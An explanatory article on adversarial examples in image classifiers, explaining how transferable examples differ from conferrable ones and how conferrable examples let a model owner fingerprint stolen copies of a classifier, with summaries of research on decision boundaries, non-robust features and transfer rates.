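# Transferable and conferrable adversarial examples: how they differ in a classifier's decision space relative to human ground truth

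## Classifiers, adversarial examples and models derived from other models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier might change its answer from "cat" to "dog" after a photograph is altered, even though people still see a cat. Some altered images are called transferable because they produce the same wrong answer in models that other people have trained separately for the same task. In a December 2019 preprint, *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum proposed that other images produce the wrong answer only in one model and models derived from it. They called these images conferrable and wanted to use them to tell a stolen copy of a model from an honest competitor's product. They presented the work at ICLR, a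 machine-learning conference, in 2021.

### Regions, boundaries and ground truth

A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten labels, including cat, dog, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label at every point in that space, including the vast majority that look like static to a person, and returns the label with the highest score. This divides the space into regions, one for each label, though a region may consist of several disconnected pieces.

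The decision boundary is the surface at which the predicted label changes. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, define a point as lying on the boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains two points with different labels. Between the cat region and the dog region, the boundary consists of the images whose "cat" and "dog" scores tie for highest. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, point out that these surfaces describe a classifier completely. Two networks with different weights but the same labelled regions give every input the same label.

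Ground truth also divides the input space into classes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function c that gives each input exactly one correct label, for example the label a human would give. Computer scientists often call the ideal labeller behind c the oracle. No one has an oracle in practice, so people label the images instead. The idealisation is still useful because it gives ground truth a boundary, somewhere among the images that are neither clearly cats nor clearly dogs, against which a model's boundary can be compared. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, so a model can agree with c on nearly all of them and still have its boundaries in the wrong places.

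The decision boundaries of ordinary networks pass very close to ordinary photographs. Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. From each image they searched for the shortest step that changes the network's label, then for the shortest such step at right angles to the first, and so on through 50 directions. For a conventionally trained network with 95.25% accuracy, a step of length 0.25 in the nearest direction reduced accuracy to 1.91%. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a step of that length spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.0045, roughly one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A step of the same length in the tenth direction reduced accuracy to 10.48%. The boundary is therefore near in many directions at once, which Paiton and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that adversarial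 examples sit on isolated spikes of the boundary.

Training can move the decision boundary. In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples during training and feed them back to the network with their correct labels. A network that Paiton and colleagues tested after such training still had 79.93% accuracy at a step of 0.25 in the direction where the boundary was nearest, but the training lowered its accuracy on unaltered images somewhat, to 90.83%.

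### What counts as an adversarial example

According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, researchers showed in 2004 that they could construct adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. Christian Szegedy and co-authors later coined the term in work on deep networks for images.

Let x be an input with true label c(x), and let δ be a change to it. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example for the model f if three conditions hold:

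1. f(x) = c(x): the model classifies the original correctly.
2. ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: the change is no larger than a set limit.
3. f(x + δ) ≠ c(x): the model's label for the altered input differs from the true label.

Some definitions of an adversarial example do not require the model to have classified the original image correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) argues that the concept is meaningful only if it did. If a network already labels the unaltered image of a cat "dog", the alteration does not explain the error.

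The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, so its meaning depends on how we measure that size. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) lists the usual norms for doing so. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the measure used for the step lengths above. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of ε lets every pixel value move by up to ε independently of the others. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Lukas and colleagues use ℓ∞, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.15. On values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.025 is about six brightness steps per value, while 0.15 is about 38, which is no longer a subtle change.

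Definitions also differ on what the model has to get wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give three versions, which require the new prediction to differ from the model's own earlier prediction, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), from the true label of the altered input, f(x + δ) ≠ c(x + δ), or from the true label of the original, f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). If the model classified the original correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label, then f(x) = c(x) = c(x + δ), and all three versions pick out the same inputs. Condition 1 guarantees that the original was classified correctly, but it is only an assumption that the true label stays the same. The assumption is safe for small ε but poor for large ε, because a big enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, making "dog" the correct label.

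Finding an adversarial example is training run sideways. Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label, by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker who can read the weights leaves them fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss rises. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f, x, y))

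Here y is the true label, L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient, whose entries show which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The method uses only the sign of each entry and moves the value by ε in that direction, the most the ℓ∞ budget allows. A value whose gradient is exactly zero doesn't change. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many small steps and projects the image back into the budget after each one.

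An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, the target label t, so condition 3 becomes f(x + δ) = t with t ≠ c(x). For the cat, "dog", "ship" and "truck" all count as untargeted successes, but if t is "dog", only "dog" counts as a targeted success. Targeted attacks generally require a larger change, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the increase modest in their image experiments, and even smaller at higher resolution. The attacker does not have to choose the target in advance. Lukas and colleagues accept whatever wrong label their search finds and record it as the target.

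Two models may both misclassify an image without being related, but giving it the same wrong label may be evidence that they are. The strength of that evidence depends on the label. If independent models spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10, two that both misclassified an image would choose the same label about one time in nine. But Lukas and colleagues observe that an independently trained model is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for anything else. A cat that two models both label "dog" is therefore weaker evidence that they are related than a cat that both label "truck".

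### Source, surrogate and reference models

Suppose a company trains a classifier M and sells access to it, so that customers send images and receive labels. M is the source model. A surrogate model is one that somebody derives from M, either by training on M's outputs or by modifying M's weights. A reference model does the same task but is trained on ground-truth labels, without using M.

Surrogates can be made in several ways. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. In model extraction, an attacker who cannot inspect a model queries it and uses the answers to reconstruct a working equivalent. Fine-tuning continues training a model's existing weights, usually on new data. Pruning deletes the weights or neurons that contribute least. Lukas and colleagues define surrogates recursively, so a surrogate of a surrogate of M is also a surrogate of M.

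None of these techniques is improper in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. The same post accuses three competitors of extracting the capabilities of its language model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Lukas and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, so their method would not carry over to Claude without changes, and the accusation shows only that copying through an interface happens on a commercial scale.

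Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, call surrogate models "pirated" and reference models "independent". Much of the security literature, including Vassilev and colleagues, uses "surrogate" differently, for a stand-in model on which an attacker prepares adversarial examples before trying them on the real target. This stand-in may have no connection with the target's training, whereas a surrogate in the sense of Lukas and colleagues is always derived from the source model.

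What separates the two kinds of model is the thing their makers fit them to. In the simplest case, where a thief trains a new network from scratch on labels from M, the two training problems are:

- reference model R: minimise the average of L(R(x), c(x)) over the training images
- surrogate model S: minimise the average of L(S(x), M(x)) over the training images

The formulas differ only in the last term, and M(x) equals c(x) except where M is wrong. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Lukas and colleagues, the source model had a test accuracy of 89.30%, so it mislabels roughly one in ten unseen photographs. If M labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the makers of a reference model train on it with the label "cat", while the thief trains on it with the label "dog", so the surrogate's loss is computed with "dog" as the correct answer.

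*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an extracted model's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with its victim. The two goals conflict whenever the victim is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the victim's mistakes. A thief who wants a good product cares about accuracy. But someone with plenty of ground-truth labels could train their own model and would have little reason to steal one, so the typical thief trains on the victim's labels, including the wrong ones.

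Fine-tuning and pruning start from M's weights, so a surrogate made either way begins with M's errors, though further training on true labels may remove some of them. The adversarial cat, x + δ, is usually in nobody's training set, so the thief doesn't train the surrogate to label it "dog". The surrogate will still give that label if fitting M's outputs on other inputs has also reproduced M's boundary near that cat. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment, and it varies with how the surrogate was derived from M.

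### Telling a copy from a competitor

Suppose the company finds a rival service that sorts the same kinds of images. The rival may have stolen M or trained its own model independently. The company can only send images to the service and read the labels it returns, without seeing the model's weights.

Test accuracy does not show whether one model was derived from another. In a second experiment, on 100 categories of small images from the ImageNet collection, Lukas and colleagues report a test accuracy of 55.70% for the source model, 53.10% for a surrogate of the same architecture trained on the source model's labels, and 55.00% for an independent reference model of that architecture. The reference model's accuracy is closer to the source model's than the surrogate's is. Clear photographs of cats don't help distinguish the models either, since every competent classifier labels them "cat".

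A fingerprint is a set of inputs chosen to distinguish surrogates of the source model from independently trained models, together with the source model's label for each input. The owner computes it from the finished model and keeps it secret. A watermark, the main alternative, is a pattern of behaviour that the owner builds into the model. To test a suspect, the owner sends it the fingerprint inputs and measures the fingerprint agreement, which is the share of its labels that match the source's. If the agreement reaches a threshold, the owner concludes that the suspect is a surrogate. According to Yang and colleagues, such a test needs robustness, meaning that descendants of the source still give the recorded labels after a thief has modified them, and uniqueness, meaning that independently trained models do not.

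An arbitrary adversarial example may fail as a fingerprint in either of two ways. If the altered cat image is transferable, the honest competitor's model also labels it "dog", and a fingerprint made of such images would wrongly identify that model as a copy. If the alteration depends on a quirk of M that is lost in copying, the thief's model labels the image "cat" and the copy goes undetected. A conferrable example is one that M and its surrogates label "dog" but reference models do not. Lukas and colleagues rate candidates by a conferrability score, which rises with agreement among surrogates and falls with agreement among reference models.

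Lukas and colleagues use "conferrability" to mean both that a fingerprint carries over to models reused from the source and that it separates those models from independently trained ones. Later authors use the term more loosely. *FIT-Print* (2025) applies it only to the first requirement and includes the second in another requirement, resistance to false claims.

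## What makes an adversarial example transfer between independently trained models

To avoid accusing honest competitors, the owner of a source model needs to know how often and why independently trained models repeat its errors. Most of the evidence comes from research on attacks prepared on stand-in models, where any wrong label usually counts as a success. For a fingerprint, only the same wrong label matters, which changes the measured transfer rates considerably.

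### Counting transfers

The transfer rate of an adversarial example is the share of models in a given set that assign it the target label. If the target label is "dog" and three of ten independently trained models assign that label to an altered cat image, the image's transfer rate is 30%.

The transfer rate used here is the share of models that a given example fools. The attack literature usually reports the share of examples that fool a given second model, which is how *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, measures transfer. That average hides how transfer varies between examples, which matters to a model owner making a fingerprint. If 50% of the examples fool each model, each example could fool half the models, or half the examples could fool every model and the other half fool none. In the second case, the owner can discard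 the half that transfers.

The count should also leave out errors unrelated to transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts an example only if both models classified the original correctly and the first model misclassifies the altered version. Its transfer rate is the share of those examples that the second model also misclassifies, whatever wrong label it assigns.

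In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted adversarial examples transfer between large networks far more often than targeted ones. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and for each one they picked a target label far from the true one in meaning, such as "sea lion" for a pug. They made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the other four. Depending on the pair of networks, between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples fooled the second network, while between 0% and 4% of the targeted examples received the target label from it. The alterations were fairly large, averaging about 23 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value. Untargeted examples with changes below 2 steps still fooled the network they were built for but transferred poorly.

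Liu and colleagues made targeted examples transfer more often by attacking several networks at once. When they searched for an image that four networks together would give the target label, a fifth network also gave that label in 11% to 46% of cases, though the alterations were somewhat larger.

*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) examines how a second model labels adversarial examples made to fool a first. The second model may give the correct label, make the same mistake as the first, or make a different mistake. On three ten-class image datasets, most of the second models' errors were same mistakes, and the rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall error rate. But different mistakes persisted even between two networks with the same architecture and initial weights, where they accounted for around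 20% of examples in one targeted attack. Larger alterations produced more same mistakes without reducing the different ones.

The choice of label probably explains why this result differs from the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found. An untargeted search tends to end at whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, and for a cat that is often "dog" in other models too. A targeted search can require a label that is not close in any of them, as with "sea lion" and "pug". A further test by Waseda and colleagues, on photographs of 100 aircraft variants, is consistent with this. Untargeted attacks led models to the same mistake at a high rate, and targeted attacks did so less often. Two models that erred at random would agree about 1% of the time. An owner who accepts whatever wrong label the search finds, as Lukas and colleagues do, and takes no other precaution, should expect independently trained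 models to repeat the error far more often than 4% of the time.

### Adversarial directions that two models share

If each model's adversarial examples near an image occupied only a thin region of the input space, two models' regions would rarely overlap. Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which a small step fools a model, to measure how many dimensions these regions have.

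Their method starts from the gradient g of the loss at the image. A small step r raises the loss by roughly r · g. Suppose the model errs once the loss has risen by γ, and no step may be longer than ε in straight-line distance. The task is to find as many perpendicular steps as possible that each satisfy r · g ≥ γ. The steepest step allowed raises the loss by ε‖g‖, so each step has to achieve a fraction α = γ / (ε‖g‖) of that. In a space of d dimensions, the largest possible number of steps is

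k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of g along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than ‖g‖². Each step needs a component of at least α‖g‖, so at most 1/α² steps fit. If every step must achieve a fifth of the steepest rise, the limit is 25. To construct the steps, one rotates the coordinate axes until g makes the same angle with k of them, then steps along those k axes. γ is not known in advance, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the most successful steps.

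They first applied the method to two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Steps were up to 5 long, or about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly. They found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the second network. A random step of length 5 within the space these directions span also fooled the source network 99% of the time and the second network 89% of the time.

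Two convolutional networks, the type more commonly used for images, shared far fewer adversarial directions. On average, 15.18 directions fooled the source network and 2.24 transferred, although random steps within the space they spanned still fooled the source network 80% of the time and the other network 63%. The abstract's figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore applies to simple networks classifying simple images. All these counts are for untargeted attacks.

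The search method also affected how often examples transferred. Tramèr and colleagues tried a method that searches only the region around the image where the network is exactly linear. On the fully connected pair, 17% of the examples it found transferred, compared with 94% for the gradient method. Two adversarial examples made from the same image on the same network can therefore have quite different chances of transferring.

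### How far apart the boundaries lie

Such large shared regions suggest that the two models' decision boundaries lie close together. To measure this, Tramèr and colleagues start at an image x, move in a straight line along a direction u of length 1, and record where each model's label changes:

- minimum distance: MD(f, x) = the smallest ε > 0 for which f(x + εu) ≠ f(x)
- inter-boundary distance: ID(f₁, f₂, x) = |MD(f₁, x) − MD(f₂, x)|

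They used three directions: towards the nearest test image of another class, towards an adversarial example made on f₁, and towards a random input that f₁ labels differently from x. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, trained on MNIST and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection.

For most pairs of models and most directions, the models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. For example, in the direction from a digit towards the nearest digit of another class, the logistic regression's boundary is about 4 away from the starting digit, and the other models' boundaries are less than 1 away from that boundary.

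An attacker moving in the adversarial direction has to cover the sum of the two distances to cross both models' boundaries. For a pair of neural networks, the average minimum distance was 1.64 and the average inter-boundary distance was 0.32, so a step of about 1.96 is typically enough. The attacks in this experiment took steps of 5. Adversarial training of the second network increased the inter-boundary distance to 0.63, which is still far too little to stop an attack of that size. The exception was the support vector machine, which had much larger inter-boundary distances in adversarial directions when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how their implementation handles more than two classes.

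These distances measure where a label changes but not what it changes to. Two models could stop classifying an image as "cat" at the same point, with one switching to "dog" and the other to "frog". In practice, where the label changes and what it changes to seem to be linked. Waseda and colleagues computed the average inter-boundary distance over 1,000 images for each pair of their models and found that its correlation with the rate of same mistakes was below −0.90, meaning that models with closer boundaries tended to give the same wrong label more often.

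Liu and colleagues had earlier plotted the boundaries of their five ImageNet networks in a two-dimensional slice of the input space around a photograph of an anemone fish. The region of correct answers had nearly the same outline in every network, even though the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. Along one direction, three networks of the same family all changed their answer to "orange" first, but their labels diverged farther out. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its region of correct answers, and an adversarial example in that hole fools VGG-16 but not the other four networks.

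### When two vulnerable models share nothing

Tramèr and colleagues studied models that tell 3s from 7s and found that whether two accurate but vulnerable models share adversarial examples depends on the data.

They first tested an alteration that can be computed without any model. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted every digit by a length of 4 along it, towards the other class. People can still read the shifted digits easily, but the accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, that of a quadratic model from 99.3% to 51%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. For linear and quadratic models, they also proved that any accurate pair will share some adversarial examples on this task.

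They then altered two pixels in the centre of each image so that the two values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute that product but a linear model cannot, so the linear model still relies on the shape of the digit. Both models remained easy to fool, the quadratic one by changing the signs of the centre pixels and the linear one by ordinary adversarial examples, but neither alteration worked on the other model. On the original digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between them. No real dataset is built like this, but the example refutes the general hypothesis. Which adversarial examples two models share depends on which patterns in the data they have learned to use.

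### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the shared patterns are real regularities in the data that people happen not to notice. They define a feature as any function h that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

- h is useful if the average of y · h(x) is positive, so that the feature predicts the label.
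- h is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, that is, if the average of min over δ of y · h(x + δ) is positive.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a tiny alteration to the input can reverse its correlation with that label. Training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, including non-robust ones.

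To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a training set. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen target label, then used that label for training. To a person, a clear picture of a cat might now be labelled "dog". The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. With randomly chosen targets it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible shape of a cat would get the answer wrong. The new network still reached 43.7%. It could only have learned the right associations from the alterations, which must therefore contain patterns associated with "dog" in real photographs.

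On this account, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the harsher mislabelled set, made with a ResNet-50 network. The architectures that learned most from this set were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the account well, but it is a correlation across five architectures.

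Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples are artefacts of a single network. To find them, Nakkiran trained ten additional networks f₁ to f₁₀ for the same task and searched, within the perturbation budget, for an altered image x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pulls the attacked network f towards the target label t, while the second keeps the other ten networks at the true label y. Nakkiran then tested the resulting examples on a freshly trained network that was not used in the search. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, this network gave the target label to 52.1% of the examples from ordinary projected gradient descent and 0.8% of those from the new method. The two methods fooled the attacked network at similar rates (99.6% and 98.6%, respectively). With a budget in straight-line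 distance, the transfer rates were 82.5% for the ordinary method and 1.7% for the new one.

The mislabelling experiment also failed with these examples. A network trained on them reached only 2.5% accuracy on true labels, compared with 23.7% when Nakkiran used ordinary adversarial examples. The alterations evidently contained little that was typical of the target class.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They took Nakkiran's result as support, since examples without such features had turned out not to transfer. The two sides now have little to dispute. A network has some adversarial examples that exploit patterns in the data and others that exploit its own quirks, and which kind an attacker finds depends on the search. Nakkiran's result is encouraging for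 fingerprinting because it shows that an adversarial example can cause an error that independently trained models do not repeat, which is half of what a conferrable example needs. It leaves open whether a copy of the network would repeat the error. All of Nakkiran's networks were also ResNet18s, so the experiment did not test independently trained models with other architectures.

Other work limits how much the features account can explain. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that ordinary networks do not necessarily share many features, even when their architectures are similar. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), non-robust features are useful only within one way of training. For instance, adversarial examples made with a supervised learning objective transfer poorly to models that learned from images without labels, and vice versa.

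Waseda and colleagues extended the account to cases where two models make different mistakes. They altered single images so that one network gave one chosen wrong label and a second network gave another, and this worked for over 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then repeated the mislabelling experiment with each set of labels. In most cases, new networks trained on either set scored well above chance, although one CIFAR-10 result was 10.2%, which is no better than guessing. One alteration can therefore contain patterns of two classes, and two models can weigh those patterns differently.

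### Interference between features

Since 2025, several groups have looked for the cause of transfer inside the network. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) observe that networks represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions representing these features therefore cannot all be perpendicular, so increasing one feature also slightly changes others, an effect called interference. An attacker can combine many small changes to seemingly irrelevant features so that the interference adds up in favour of the wrong class.

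The best way to alter an input to fool a network depends on the angles between the network's feature directions. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if one network's arrangement of features is a rotated version of another's, the same alteration is optimal against both. They also trained small networks on artificial data from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. Correlations running through all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

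These transfer rates come from very small networks. In real image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found similar arrangements across random starting points, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. This similarity makes frequent transfer plausible in those classifiers, but it is not a measurement of transfer. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes, from toy models and a ResNet18, that superposition is at least one cause.

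Adversarial images can transfer between networks with different weights, but the networks must behave similarly near the image. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers networks that compute the same function with different internal representations. Any change to the input that fools one network also fools the other, whereas a change to the internal representations usually does not transfer.

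The training history of both models also matters. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends more on the relationship between the two models than on the attack or the tested model alone. A shared backbone, the main body of the network, made the larger difference for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data did for another. Models that two companies build from the same public pretrained network may therefore make the same errors even if neither company copied the other. An owner who measures transfer only on models trained from scratch would miss these shared errors.

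### How far adversarial examples transfer now

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests overstate transfer, because a large alteration can damage an image enough to confuse any model. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with seven methods, including several designed to transfer, and tested them on three networks with different architectures. They used 500 images that every network classified correctly before the attack. The table gives the average success rate across the three networks.

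| What counts as success | Budget per pixel value | Projected gradient descent | Best of the seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| The target label | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| The target label | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

With a small perturbation budget and a fixed target label, almost no adversarial examples transfer, but this is not a general rate. Nakkiran used the same basic method, projected gradient descent, and got 52.1% targeted transfer at 8/255 between networks of one architecture, with only ten labels. Lukas and colleagues also used small images, and their largest budget was more than twice the largest in the table.

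Sharing an architecture does not guarantee transfer either. Wang and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with adversarial training and one without, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Examples made by projected gradient descent on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time, counting any wrong label as a success.

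The choice of source network can matter more than the choice of attack. When Wang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on an adversarially trained network, with perturbations of up to 16/255, the untargeted examples fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests this is because adversarially trained networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, while the alterations that fool an ordinary network are more specific to that network. An owner whose source model is robust may therefore find it harder to produce adversarial examples that honest competitors' independently trained models classify correctly.

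## What makes an adversarial example conferrable

Nakkiran's adversarial examples rarely fooled independently trained networks. A conferrable example must also fool copies of the network it was made on, so its definition refers to the source model, its surrogates (the copies) and the reference models (the independently trained networks).

### The three conditions

Let x be a photograph of a cat, x′ = x + δ the altered version, and t the target label, here "dog". In the February 2020 version of their paper, Lukas and colleagues call x′ conferrable if three conditions hold:

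1. The source model assigns t to x′.
2. Nearly all surrogates of the source model assign t to x′.
3. Almost no reference model assigns t to x′.

The alteration must also stay within the perturbation budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If a reference model labels the altered image of a cat "frog", the image can still be conferrable, because the reference model has not repeated the source model's error. *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Lukas, 2024), a doctoral thesis that restates the method, describes a conferrable example as one that reference models misclassify in a different way. That description is narrower than the formula in the same chapter, which treats "cat" and "frog" alike.

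### The conferrability score

"Nearly all" and "almost no" are vague, so Lukas and colleagues combine two transfer rates into a single number. If S is a set of surrogates and R a set of reference models, the definitions are:

- Transfer(F, x′, t) = the share of models f in the set F for which f(x′) = t
- Confer(S, R, x′, t) = Transfer(S, x′, t) · (1 − Transfer(R, x′, t))

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen surrogate classifies the example as "dog" and a randomly chosen reference model doesn't. The table shows the score for some cases with ten models of each kind.

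| Surrogates that answer "dog" | Reference models that answer "dog" | Conferrability score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

An image scores 0 if it fools every model or none of them. It scores 1 only if all the surrogates give it the target label and none of the reference models do.

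Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. The image in the last row fools half of each group, so the owner learns nothing about where a model came from when it answers "dog", yet the image scores 0.25. An image that fools a quarter of the surrogates and no reference models also scores 0.25, but in that case "dog" is strong evidence that the model is a surrogate. Subtracting the reference models' transfer rate from the surrogates' would distinguish the two images, giving 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The conferrability score exceeds this difference by Transfer(R) · (1 − Transfer(S)), which is zero when every surrogate gives the target label or no reference model does.

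This ambiguity matters little if the owner keeps only examples with very high scores. Lukas keeps an example if it scores at least 0.95 on 18 surrogates and 18 reference models that the owner has trained. If even one surrogate fails to give the target label, or one reference model gives it, the score is at most 17/18, or about 0.944. An example therefore passes only if every surrogate gives the target label and no reference model does.

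The formula has no separate term for the source model's answer, because the owner records as the target whatever wrong label the source model gives. It also leaves out the correct label, so a high score alone does not show that "dog" is a mistake.

### Why the wrong label has to match

Lukas and colleagues count an answer as evidence of copying only if it matches the target label. If any wrong answer counted, a badly trained model that guesses at random among ten labels would be wrong on about 90% of the fingerprint, and the owner would take it for a copy. The guessing model gives the target label only about 10% of the time, while a good copy should give it on most of the inputs.

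A model could also match target labels by favouring one answer. If every target label were "dog", a broken model that answered "dog" to every input would have a fingerprint agreement of 100%. Lukas avoids this by balancing the target labels. With ten classes, each class is the target for about a tenth of the inputs, so the broken model's agreement falls to about 10%.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 watermarking and fingerprinting schemes and formalises the test a judge would apply. For the fingerprint of Lukas and colleagues, an input x′ counts against a suspect model f only if f(x′) = t and t differs from the correct label of x′. If t could be the correct label, an accuser could submit clear photographs with their correct labels, and every competent model would appear to be a copy.

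If an exact match is required, a surrogate that labels the altered cat "frog" counts as a miss, even though it may well have inherited the source model's weakness near that image. Waseda and colleagues found that two networks can make different mistakes on the same adversarial example even if they share an architecture and initial weights. Compared with counting any error, requiring the target label cannot raise the transfer rate among surrogates or reference models, and may lower it. This helps the owner if the rate drops more among reference models, which is plausible because the makers of surrogates train them to reproduce the source model's labels.

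### Two senses of "transferable"

Lukas and colleagues use "transferable" in two ways, one in each of two diagrams that appear in both their paper and Lukas's thesis. One diagram shows conferrable examples as a subset of targeted transferable ones, so every conferrable example is transferable. In the accompanying text, an example is transferable if it is "adversarial to any model". The other diagram shows the decision space of a classifier with two labels. Here transferable examples lie where the boundaries of surrogate and reference models coincide, and conferrable examples lie where those boundaries differ, so no conferrable example is transferable.

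Both diagrams are correct if "transferable" has a wide sense in one and a narrow sense in the other:

- In the wide sense, an example is transferable if at least one model besides the source gives it the target label, whatever that model's origin.
- In the narrow sense, an example is transferable if independently trained models give it the target label too.

The set diagram requires the wide sense, and the boundary diagram requires the narrow one. In the set diagram, "adversarial to any model" must therefore mean "adversarial to at least one other model", because an example that fools every model cannot be conferrable. The table applies both senses to three clear cases.

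| Models that label the altered cat "dog" | Transferable, wide sense | Transferable, narrow sense | Conferrable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model only | No | No | No |
| The source model and its surrogates | Yes | No | Yes |
| The source model, its surrogates and reference models | Yes | Yes | No |

The literature commonly uses "transferable" in the wide sense. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* defines transferability as the ability of examples generated on one model to fool another, without specifying whether the two are related. In their abstract, Lukas and colleagues describe conferrable examples as a subclass of targeted transferable ones, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues repeat that description. *Meta concerns in MLSecPriv May2025* (2025), a set of slides on machine-learning security, likewise contrasts conferrable examples with "other transferable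 ones".

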